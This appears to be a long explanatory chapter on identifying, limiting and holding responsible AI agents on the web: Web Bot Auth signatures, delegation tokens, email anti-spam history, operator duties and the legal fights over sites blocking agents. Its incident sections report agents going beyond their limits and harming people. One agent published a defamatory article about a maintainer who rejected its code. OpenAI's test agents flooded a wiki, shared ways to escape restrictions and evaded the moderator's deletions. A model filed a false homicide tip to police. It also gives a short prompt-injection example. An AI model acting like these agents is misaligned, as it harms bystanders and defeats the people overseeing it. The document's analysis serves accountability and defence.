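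This kind of delegation suits a ticket seller that allows two tickets per customer. The seller can let agents buy tickets and still stop one person from sending a thousand agents, and it can suspend the credential behind any agent that breaks the rules. A forum that wants to hear only from people gains much less, because an agent with a borrowed credential passes the same check as its owner.

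## Signed identity for AI agents

An agent that doesn't pose as a person can prove which company runs it. Sites have long wanted crawlers to do this, but the usual ways for a bot to identify itself are easy to fake or hard to maintain.

### How bots have named themselves

A program that requests a page normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software. Site owners use these names in a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away from some pages. But anyone can copy a name. Someone looking for private keys on Manić's podcast site probably copied Common Crawl's. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a site that responds by blocking the name penalizes the crawler whose name was copied. Many agents also send an ordinary browser's string so that pages display properly.

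Network addresses are harder to fake. An operator can publish a list of the addresses its bot uses, and a site can check each visitor's address against it. But many agents run on rented cloud servers, whose addresses pass from one customer to the next. A bot that moves to new servers loses the good reputation of its old addresses and may inherit a bad reputation from previous users of the new ones.

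A site can also use a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the name registered for an address. If the name belongs to the claimed operator, the site looks up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. It needs this second step because whoever controls an address can register a false name for it.

Operators identify their bots in different ways. In July 2025, the hosting company Vercel was using a mixture of methods to verify over 100 bots, according to meeting minutes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. At the same meeting, the BBC said that bots made 23% of the requests to its website and complained that few of them published their addresses.

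### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth replaces these methods with a cryptographic signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 2026 draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

The operator first creates a pair of matching keys. The agent keeps the private key, and the operator publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own domain. The private key signs a message, and the public key checks the signature:

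signature = sign(private key, message)

check(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

If anyone changes the message, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

Suppose a shopping agent whose operator owns agent.example visits shop.example at noon. It signs these details:

| Detail | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | shop.example | Makes the signature useless at other sites |
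| Location of the keys | agent.example | Tells the shop where to find the public key |
| Creation time | 12:00:00 | Shows when the agent signed |
| Expiry time | 12:01:00 | Limits how long the signature works |
| Key identifier | A fingerprint of the public key | Picks out the right key if the file holds several |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Keeps signatures made for other purposes from counting |

The visit then goes as follows:

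1. The agent sends its request with the signature and these details attached.
2. The shop fetches the key file from agent.example, unless it already has a recent copy.
3. It finds the key with the matching identifier and checks the signature and the times.
4. If everything is valid, the shop records the request under agent.example and applies whatever rule it has for that operator.

If the shop can't fetch the file, it can't tell whether the signature is genuine. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than invalid, and to fall back on their other checks.

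### What a signature stops

An impostor can still write "agent.example" in a request but can't produce a signature that matches the key published there. A site could lose this protection if it keeps all the keys it has collected in one list and accepts a signature that matches any of them. A spammer could get the site to store a key from spam.example, then sign with that key while claiming to come from agent.example. The site therefore has to look up the key under the address the visitor claims.

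Anyone who obtains a copy of the signature can reuse it until it expires. If it covers only the details in the table, they can also change the page, the action and the text. On a comment form, they could post an advertisement under the agent's name.

Encryption makes a signature hard to copy because only parties that handle the request can see it, as Meunier (2025) agreed in an early discussion. Patton (2025), who also works for Cloudflare, still worried that the signature might not be secure enough and proposed tying it to the encrypted connection.

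Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check for reused signatures. An agent that posts comments would be wise to sign two optional fields as well, the page's path and a hash of the comment's text.

A stolen private key is a bigger problem because the draft has no way to cancel it immediately. The operator can remove the matching public key from its file, but sites accept the stolen key until their copies of the file expire. The sample file in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day.

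### What it leaves open

A valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major say explicitly that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026), a post by a company that sells bot protection, gives the example of an agent that behaves well for six months and then changes because its operator has a new business model. Its signatures remain valid after the change.

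An operator with a bad record can also start again at a new address. It doesn't have to buy another domain, because subdomains are free. The owner of spam.example can sign as a.spam.example today and b.spam.example tomorrow. A site that blocks or limits signed agents should usually count all the subdomains of a domain together. It also has reason to treat an unfamiliar domain the way a forum treats a new account.

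The signature also does not identify the user. If 100 of an agent service's million users send spam, a site that blocks the service turns away almost 10,000 honest users for every spammer. In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argued that agents hide users from the sites they visit. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one user's account without blocking everyone else on the same agent.

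Any such ID involves the same trade-off as a personhood credential. Using one ID on every site would let sites track the user, while using a separate ID on each would let a spammer banned from one site keep spamming others.

### Who signs and who checks

Honest agents have a good reason to sign. In slides for the IETF, Google's reCAPTCHA team called agents "guilty by association" because abuse often involves automation, and argued that agents would need special treatment to succeed.

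Several large operators have started:

| Operator | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents |
| Meta | A small number of requests from its assistant Muse and one of its crawlers |

Amazon's signature currently uses one key for the whole service, so a site can't use it to identify which Amazon customer sent an agent. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys. Google still advises sites to rely mainly on IP addresses and reverse DNS.

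Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, noticed the signatures, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Segura reported that so few requests carried them that sites still needed browser fingerprinting.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, so its customers don't have to write their own software. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers, and Vercel and Shopify have added support for the protocol. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same protocol.

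The standard is behind schedule. The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, and the group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, called for finished specifications to go to the IETF's steering group in April 2026. The working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September, and the details can still change.

### IDs and proof of delegation

Some researchers want agents to carry more than their operator's name. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the ID to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified for AI systems that could have a large effect, such as those that move money or contact people.

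An ID still wouldn't show what the user had asked the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the systems that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. The agent would carry one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a third that records what the user has allowed it to do.

For example, a user could let an agent spend up to $100 at shop.example before six o'clock. The shop would check that the permission was genuine, that it belonged to this agent and that the order was within the permission's limits. If hidden text on another page tricked the agent into ordering a $900 camera, the shop would refuse the order.

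Delegation is less effective against comment spam, because a person who wants fifty fake reviews can give an agent permission to post them. But the permission would be evidence of who asked for the reviews, so the site could ban that person and still admit the agent service's other users.

Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. A request can carry two signatures, such as one from an agent and one from the remote browser it uses, but they show only that the browser passed on the agent's request. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take delegation to standards bodies, though Rijo notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members.

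Neither proposal helps with an agent that doesn't declare itself. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, therefore recommends that services also limit the action itself, for instance with a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation or a way to undo the result.

### What happened with email

Email had a similar problem because anyone could put a false sender's address on a message. Three standards now work together to prevent this. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a signature, which the receiver checks against a public key published under the domain. DMARC checks that a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the owner of the "From" domain ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

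Spammers could comply too, by registering their own domains and signing their mail correctly, so a mail filter can't give much credit for a signature alone. Lindahl's *Web Bot Auth* (2025) is an email from Common Crawl's Greg Lindahl to the working group, and its header records how one server scored it for spam. An email needed 5 points to count as spam. The server added 0.1 points because the email had a DKIM signature and subtracted 0.1 because the signature was valid, so under this server's settings a valid signature made no difference to the score. Passing SPF subtracted 0.001 points, and the email's wording subtracted 1.9.

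Authentication is more useful once a domain has a record. On the earlier blog, 80% of comments are spam, so the odds that a new comment is spam start at 4:1. If a signed agent service has already posted 1,000 comments there and 20 were spam, its next comment can start at 20:980, or about 1:49. If that comment contains "casino", which is 50 times as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate comments, the odds rise only to about 1:1, and a moderator could review it. An unsigned comment with the same word would have odds of 200:1. A signed comment from a domain the blog has never seen still starts at 4:1.

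The record is worth keeping only because nobody else can post under the agent service's name. If any spammer could, the blog could infer little about the next comment from the service's 980 good ones.

At the working group's November 2025 meeting in Montréal, according to minutes from the IETF (2025), John Levine said that email reputation was still imperfect after three decades. He urged the group to study the bad ideas from those years as well. Email also shows how a voluntary standard can become compulsory. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to adopt all three standards.

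### Small operators and private browsing

Several people at the Montréal meeting thought the group was solving the wrong problem. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without endangering anonymous browsing. Alissa Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour. Daniel Gillmor imagined Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, using a bot to check the prices an anonymous shopper would get. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices.

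In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) add that housing and job sites might block bots that look for discrimination, and government sites might block bots that track law enforcement.

The usual reply is that signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that an unsigned request gives a site no information about the sender, and that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat it differently. But sites may treat unsigned requests differently anyway. "No signature, no entry" is already on Loosemore's checklist for requests from agents.

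Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so few sites could reject all unsigned traffic. They are more likely to let signed agents through and give everyone else more CAPTCHAs and stricter invisible checks. People who delete their browsing history would then find it harder to get through than an agent from a large company would.

Signing could help or hurt small operators. Nottingham, whose paper sets out the dispute without taking a side, explains that it could help them because they wouldn't need their own network addresses and could change hosts without losing their reputation. Creating a key is also easy, but getting sites to trust it is difficult. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents and signs their requests, compares the signature to a passport that is only as useful as the number of places that accept it. Gillmor feared that the main result would be a fast lane for wealthy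 operators.

### Network companies as gatekeepers

Whether a site accepts a signed agent often depends on the company that carries the site's traffic. To join Cloudflare's list of verified bots or signed agents, an operator has to apply, follow a policy and send enough traffic, according to Agent Community, a site critical of the scheme. Cloudflare also removes agents that become inactive. A hobbyist's agent that makes ten requests a day could fail to qualify even if it signs every request correctly.

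The protocol doesn't require such a list. Any site can fetch a key and check a signature itself, without having dealt with the operator before. Cloudflare has also published a format that lets others compile their own lists of signing agents. But the owner of a small blog is unlikely to assess hundreds of operators and will probably accept the network company's default. That gives the company a lot of influence over which agents can use the web, even if every blog can overrule the default.

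### Anonymous credentials for bots

Rescorla and Barnes propose a way for a bot to show that it is acceptable without giving its name. The bot first registers with an organisation they call an anchor, which might check that its operator is a registered company or charge $100. When the bot visits a site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the anchor has endorsed it, without revealing which of the anchor's bots it is. The site then gives it a credential for a limited number of requests. A bot can use its endorsement only once per site in each period, so it can't get around the limit by asking for another credential.

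This would let a site limit a price-comparison bot's traffic without identifying the bot, but the site couldn't ban a particular bot or keep a record of its conduct. If an anchor has endorsed 500 bots and one of them posts spam, the site has to tolerate the spam, restrict all 500, or persuade the anchor to act.

Like personhood credentials, a fee for endorsement would protect one large site better than many small ones. If each site accepts 20 comments a day from a bot and each comment earns a cent, a spammer would need 500 days to earn back a $100 fee on a single forum, but only one day on 500 blogs.

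Rescorla and Barnes describe their draft as early work that has had little security analysis. The two approaches could suit different parts of a site. A bot that only reads prices can do little harm if its traffic is limited, but a site has more reason to ask for a name from an agent that posts publicly.

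## Holding the operator responsible

A signature can show which company runs an agent, but it doesn't let a site switch the agent off. The operator and the host (the company whose machines the agent runs on) can do that, but they need a reason to. Email administrators learned to give hosts a reason by penalizing those that carried spam.

### Blocklists

Before accepting a message, a mail server can look up the network address it came from in a blocklist, a shared list of addresses that have sent spam, and refuse the message if the address is listed. A spammer can get around this by moving to a new address, at least until the list's maintainers add that one too.

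Once a spammer's address is on a blocklist, the host can't rent it to anyone else who wants to send email. If the host ignores complaints, the blocklist's maintainers can also list neighbouring addresses, so that honest customers' mail starts to bounce. Suppose a spammer pays the host $2,000 a month, and 500 other customers pay $20 each. If the wider listing drives away a quarter of those customers, the host loses $2,500 a month, which is more than the spammer pays.

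This pressure works by deliberately blocking legitimate mail, which is hard on people who merely chose the same host as a spammer. It also has little effect on a host with few honest customers to lose. The remaining option is to approach the companies that connect the host to the internet.

### The McColo shutdown

McColo, a web host in San Jose, California, housed the control centres of many botnets (networks of hijacked computers). These botnets sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008). Brian Krebs, then a Washington Post blogger, collected evidence for several months and contacted the two main companies that connected McColo to the internet. McColo went offline on 11 November 2008.

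Spam fell immediately after McColo lost its connection, by 70% according to Google (2009) and by about 60% according to Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists. When McColo regained a connection for a few hours through the telecoms company Telia, its bots started sending spam again, so it is hard to attribute the drop to anything but the disconnection.

Reported declines in spam after the McColo shutdown ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suspected that the lowest figures came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge found that some filters worked less well afterward, according to Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009).

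Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reported that spam began to rise again after two weeks and was back to its old level after four months. If spam fell by 60% to 70% and then rose steadily, the shutdown prevented about five or six weeks' worth of it. That is a good result for one blogger's work, but according to eWeek, Google thought spammers were also changing their methods to survive another such shutdown.

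### Rules for bulk senders

Large mailbox providers can put pressure on senders directly. The rules that Gmail and Yahoo introduced in 2024 require bulk senders to sign their mail with DKIM, include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing emails, and honour unsubscribe requests within two days. Senders must also keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3%, which means fewer than 30 complaints per 10,000 emails.

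A complaint rate measures whether recipients wanted the mail, however well a language model wrote it. Gmail also adds up the mail from all of a company's subdomains when deciding who is a bulk sender, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting its mail among them. But someone can send many unwanted emails without reaching the threshold of 5,000 a day.

### An agent with an unknown operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires that a human who understands the changes be involved in any new code. In February 2026, Shambaugh rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. According to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent searched for Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then published an article that accused the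 maintainer of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people had installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Shambaugh pointed out that no central company could shut such agents down. But this agent submitted its code, posted its comments and published its blog through GitHub, so GitHub could have cut it off from its audience, though the program would have kept running. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because it was a public record of what had happened.

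The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. A later post on The Shamblog reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing about the criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

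Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. Even if the agent had acted without instructions, the operator had given it a blog, told it to post often and chosen not to supervise it. The file that defined its personality also included an instruction not to "stand down" when it was right, though the operator wasn't sure when that line had appeared, because the agent could edit the file.

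### iLands

In September 2026, agents on a platform called iLands began emailing journalists, academics and lawyers with unsolicited offers of services. One offered to check an article's facts for $20. Another asked to be paid for describing what exposed surveillance cameras showed. According to Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, people set up these agents, which are supposed to earn money to pay for their own computing.

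Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Most asked for a donation or payment for work. The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised and said that neither the platform nor any person had organised the emails. That may be true, since 40 agents looking for someone interested in AI consciousness could each have found Sebo independently, but the result for him was the same as if someone had planned it.

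iLands added a link that lets people unsubscribe from its agents' emails. Tang said the company was still reviewing limits on sending, ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person, and controls for ending contact. The agents often wrote that they weren't making any money. Ordinary spammers stop when they lose money, but these agents could continue for as long as someone was willing to pay for their computing.

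### The labs' own agents

From 24 May 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone could edit, to exchange answers to their test questions and methods for escaping their restrictions. Before then, the wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years. The agents made roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They weren't advertising anything, but they left a volunteer with the same cleanup work as a spam campaign.

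The wiki's moderator noticed the agents' pages on 2 June and started deleting them by hand. For a few days that month, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Business Today (2026). When the agents detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backups whose names began with "ZZZ". Visitors from OpenAI's office network appeared on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day. Willison lists one last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. The clean-up took the moderator tens of hours.

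OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the episode until 5 September, after outside researchers had published a report and Reuters had asked about it. OpenAI said it had treated such behaviour as a research question. When its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, it treated the break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. The distinction made little difference to the wiki's moderator, who had to deal with the agents without knowing what they were.

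Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found almost 30 edits by AI agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

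Anthropic had smaller cases of the same kind. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form to say it might have information about a killing. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

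Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). One false tip is easy to discard, but the police responded that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

| Incident | Who could have stopped it | How the victim could reach them | How long it took |
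|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | The operator, or GitHub for the account and blog | A public appeal, or a complaint to GitHub | About six days for the operator to come forward |
| iLands | iLands for all its agents, or each owner for one | The founder's social media account, and later an unsubscribe link | At most six days from Sebo's first email to the link |
| DseWiki | OpenAI, and probably Microsoft, whose cloud addresses made 98.5% of the edits | No contact given, though about half the account names referred to OpenAI | 20 days from the moderator's discovery until the edits stopped |
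| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Anthropic contacted them | 81 days until the police heard |

### What operators should have to do

In all four cases somebody had the power to stop the agent, but the person it was bothering had no quick way to ask them. An agent that writes to strangers or posts on their sites should therefore give an address for complaints. The operator could publish the address alongside its Web Bot Auth keys. The address needn't reveal the operator's name, since Shambaugh mainly needed somebody to stop the agent, and a host can forward a complaint without identifying its customer.

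People could use a complaint address to silence an agent they dislike, or flood the address with AI-written complaints. A sensible rule would be to immediately stop the agent from contacting the complainant, but shut it down only after a person has reviewed the case. That gives a victim quick relief with little harm to an honest operator.

Limits on sending have to cover all of an operator's agents together. If a platform has 5,000 agents and lets each send one email a month to any one person, that person could get 5,000 emails a month without any agent breaking the rule. The platform could instead use one token bucket per recipient to limit how often all its agents together can email that person, and keep one list of people who have asked not to hear from any of them. A wiki can't easily apply a shared limit itself when the agents use 3,700 names, but the operator knows that they are all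 its own.

An operator also needs a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation. Deleting pages from DseWiki only prompted the agents to make more, whereas OpenAI could end their sessions. The control should stop every copy of the agent, and the host should preferably have one too. The matplotlib agent's operator could presumably have turned it off at any time but did not.

Logs make it possible to work out afterwards what happened. They should record the agent's instructions, the model it used, and everything it submitted to other sites. Shambaugh could only give odds because the available records covered little beyond the agent's activity on GitHub, and the operator could have invented the rest. A copy of the logs held by the host would be more convincing. But logs can contain private messages and passwords, so the host should keep them only for a limited time and restrict who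 can read them.

A small operator could meet these duties with an email address, a spending cap, an off switch and some disk space. A company that runs thousands of agents would also need someone to read the complaints, which is probably the largest cost. If the company doesn't pay anyone to do this, volunteers like the wiki's moderator do it instead.

### What the law requires

The law covers parts of this. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires even a single commercial email to include a postal address and a working way to opt out, and the sender must honor an opt-out request within ten business days. An agent's offer to check an article for $20 looks commercial, but a question about consciousness does not. The act was written for email, so it does little for a blog owner with spam in the comments. European rules are stricter and generally require senders to get a person's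 consent before sending them marketing email.

Defamation law could in principle help someone in Shambaugh's position. An American can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make a company such as GitHub hand over account records. This process is slow and expensive, and the records may lead only to a throwaway email address. Hacking law may apply if an agent gets past a barrier.

For AI companies, the main duty to report comes from the European Union. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.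 A report to the AI Office also doesn't necessarily reach the owner of the affected site.

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, and two members of Congress said the company had refused to answer when they asked about similar cases. OpenAI then created its own disclosure framework and published six incidents under it in September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI published four more in October, including two it classed as critical but had discovered and disclosed only months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

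Voluntary disclosure lets a company decide how closely anyone looks. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to review the Hugging Face breach, but it set the terms. The review covered roughly a week of activity, and the researchers had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such reviewers depend on the company's goodwill for future access. A law could give site owners a right to prompt notice, even if an investigation is still under way. The notice could be short, with the dates, the pages affected and a contact.

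### Where self-hosted agents escape

Penalties work only on operators whom somebody can find. If p is the chance that one attempt leads to a penalty and F is its size, the spammer's sum becomes

s × r × v > c + p × F

In the earlier example, fluent spam earned $0.005 per attempt. A $1,000 penalty would cancel that income if one attempt in 200,000 led to it. A company that signs its agents' requests, or pays for cloud servers in its own name, can expect a far higher chance of a penalty per attempt if it spams on a large scale. For someone who runs an agent on a hijacked computer, p is close to zero, so even a very large penalty has little effect.

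Self-hosted agents also lack the weakness that made the McColo shutdown effective. McColo's botnets needed orders from a few control centres, but an agent can choose its own next step. If its operator downloads an open model and runs it at home, no AI company can cut off access either. Compliance with the duties to keep logs and provide a stop control then depends entirely on the operator.

Such an agent still needs an internet connection, and usually an email account or a place to publish. The companies that provide these can close an account after complaints, whoever owns the machine. An internet provider can disconnect a home, but this punishes everyone who lives there. The operator can also start again elsewhere, since an OpenClaw agent keeps its personality and memory in text files that take seconds to copy.

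## Whether a site may turn an agent away

A site's owner may not want an agent even if its operator signs its requests, answers complaints and keeps good logs. In autumn 2026, Amazon, several banks and an airline turned away agents that were doing ordinary tasks for their users. Blocking spam scripts never raised this problem, because no customer was relying on them.

### Ways to refuse

The mildest refusal is a request in the site's robots.txt file. A well-behaved crawler reads the file first and obeys it, but the file can't stop a program that ignores it. In the Cloudflare blog post *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker therefore call its entries preferences and not blocks. Cloudflare is testing a more detailed entry, `search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference`, which means a crawler may index the page, quote from it and link back, but may not train a model on it.

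Nearly four in ten of the world's top sites use robots.txt to turn away "well-behaved AI crawlers", according to *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026 by Zyte, which sells tools for collecting data from websites. The same sites are still open to any crawler that ignores the file.

Terms of service are a contract, so a site can enforce them in court against someone who has agreed to them. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives the example of hiQ, which copied profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held in 2022 that copying public data was not unauthorised access under hacking law. But a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. A contract is much less useful against a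 spammer with a throwaway account, because the site would first have to find the spammer.

A technical block refuses a request based on the visitor's name, address, signature or behaviour. Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved, as Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. This stops unfamiliar crawlers that a list of banned names would miss, but it also keeps out every new operator until the publisher approves it.

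A site that can block visitors can also charge them. Cloudflare opened a marketplace for paid crawling in 2025 and has since announced a tool that lets a site charge visitors it selects, human or automated, for pages and data, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

In September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from shopping on its site. Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons (Bishop, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026). It had first asked Meta to remove the agent, and Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

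Other companies followed in October. JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab confirmed they were keeping agents out of customer accounts. Delta Air Lines stopped agents from booking tickets, and the review site Yelp said it admitted only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. These cases come from a report by The Verge, which Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes. Users also reported that their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, though bot detection can cause such failures by accident.

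Banks have the clearest security argument for blocking agents. Some customers give an agent their login and password, and a person in the banking industry cited in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) explained that a bank can't treat the resulting transactions as unauthorised, because the customer shared the credentials. The article also cites an Axios report that some agents had attempted actions their users did not appear to have asked for. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called outside agents "just too risky" and said the bank was developing tools to manage the danger.

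There is less evidence of actual harm. Morgan Stanley blocked agents without having seen any unauthorised ones. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said it was "not many". His stated reason for blocking them was control over "authentication and the experience", and only authentication is a security matter.

Elsewhere, money is part of the reason for turning agents away. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, argues that a business that has spent twenty years getting to know its customers doesn't want an intermediary to keep their data and take a share of the profit. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars from advertising, which depends on people looking at the page, as SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out during an earlier dispute over a shopping agent. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant.

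Meta's answer was that a site that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. How much that matters depends on whether the customer comes back in person. Suppose a shop earns $1 from the goods in an average order and another 50 cents from the advertisements and extra items that a human shopper sees. An order placed by an agent earns only the $1. Blocking agents then pays if

share of blocked customers who return × $1.50 > $1

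or, in other words, if more than two-thirds of them return. Amazon might reach that share, but a small shop with many competitors probably wouldn't. This may help to explain why Shopify, whose software runs a large number of small shops, has opened them to agents, and why Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites. A bank's customers are even less likely to leave over a blocked agent, since moving an account is a nuisance.

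### Cloudflare's default rules

Most small sites don't negotiate with Meta or write their own blocking rules. They use whatever settings their network company supplies, and more than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced new defaults for sites that join its network from 15 September, which treat automated visitors according to their purpose:

| Category | What the program does | Default for a new site |
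|---|---|---|
| Search | Indexes pages to answer questions about them later | Allowed |
| Agent | Does a job for a person, usually at once, such as fetching a page for ChatGPT or driving a Chrome browser | Blocked on pages with advertisements |
| Training | Collects text to train a model | Blocked on pages with advertisements |

An owner can change any of the three settings to block everywhere, only on pages with advertisements, or nowhere (Cloudflare, 2026). Lee and Becker explain the defaults by reasoning that an advertisement suggests the owner wanted a person to see the page, while a search engine sends people back to it.

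Under Cloudflare's new rules, a crawler with several purposes gets the strictest rule that applies to any of them. Google's crawler collects pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks training also blocks Google's crawler, unless the site's owner opted out of the change. Cloudflare wants companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose, so that small sites no longer have to accept training to appear in search results. But an owner who ticked "Block AI bots" earlier and missed the notices could lose visitors from Google.

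The defaults also show that a good record no longer guarantees entry. Cloudflare used to let in every bot it had verified. Now verification only makes a bot eligible, and whether it gets in depends on the site's rule for its category.

These rules do little about comment spam because they protect pages with advertisements. They may block an agent from fetching a recipe for one cook, but they leave the comment form on an ad-free page open to it.

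### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case about refusing agents began about ten months before the Muse block. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Its optional Assistant can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

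In November 2024, Amazon told Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on its site, and Perplexity agreed. But after Perplexity released its Comet browser, the browser's Assistant began shopping there. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant violated its terms of service by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an agent. Amazon based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both concern access to a computer without permission.

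On 9 March 2026 a district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until the case was over. The court thought Perplexity probably lacked authorisation, even if Amazon's customers had given it permission, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It had a precedent in the Ninth Circuit's 2016 ruling in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Under that ruling, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly given that company their passwords.

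The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it in mid-March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion reached that result in these steps:

1. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool.
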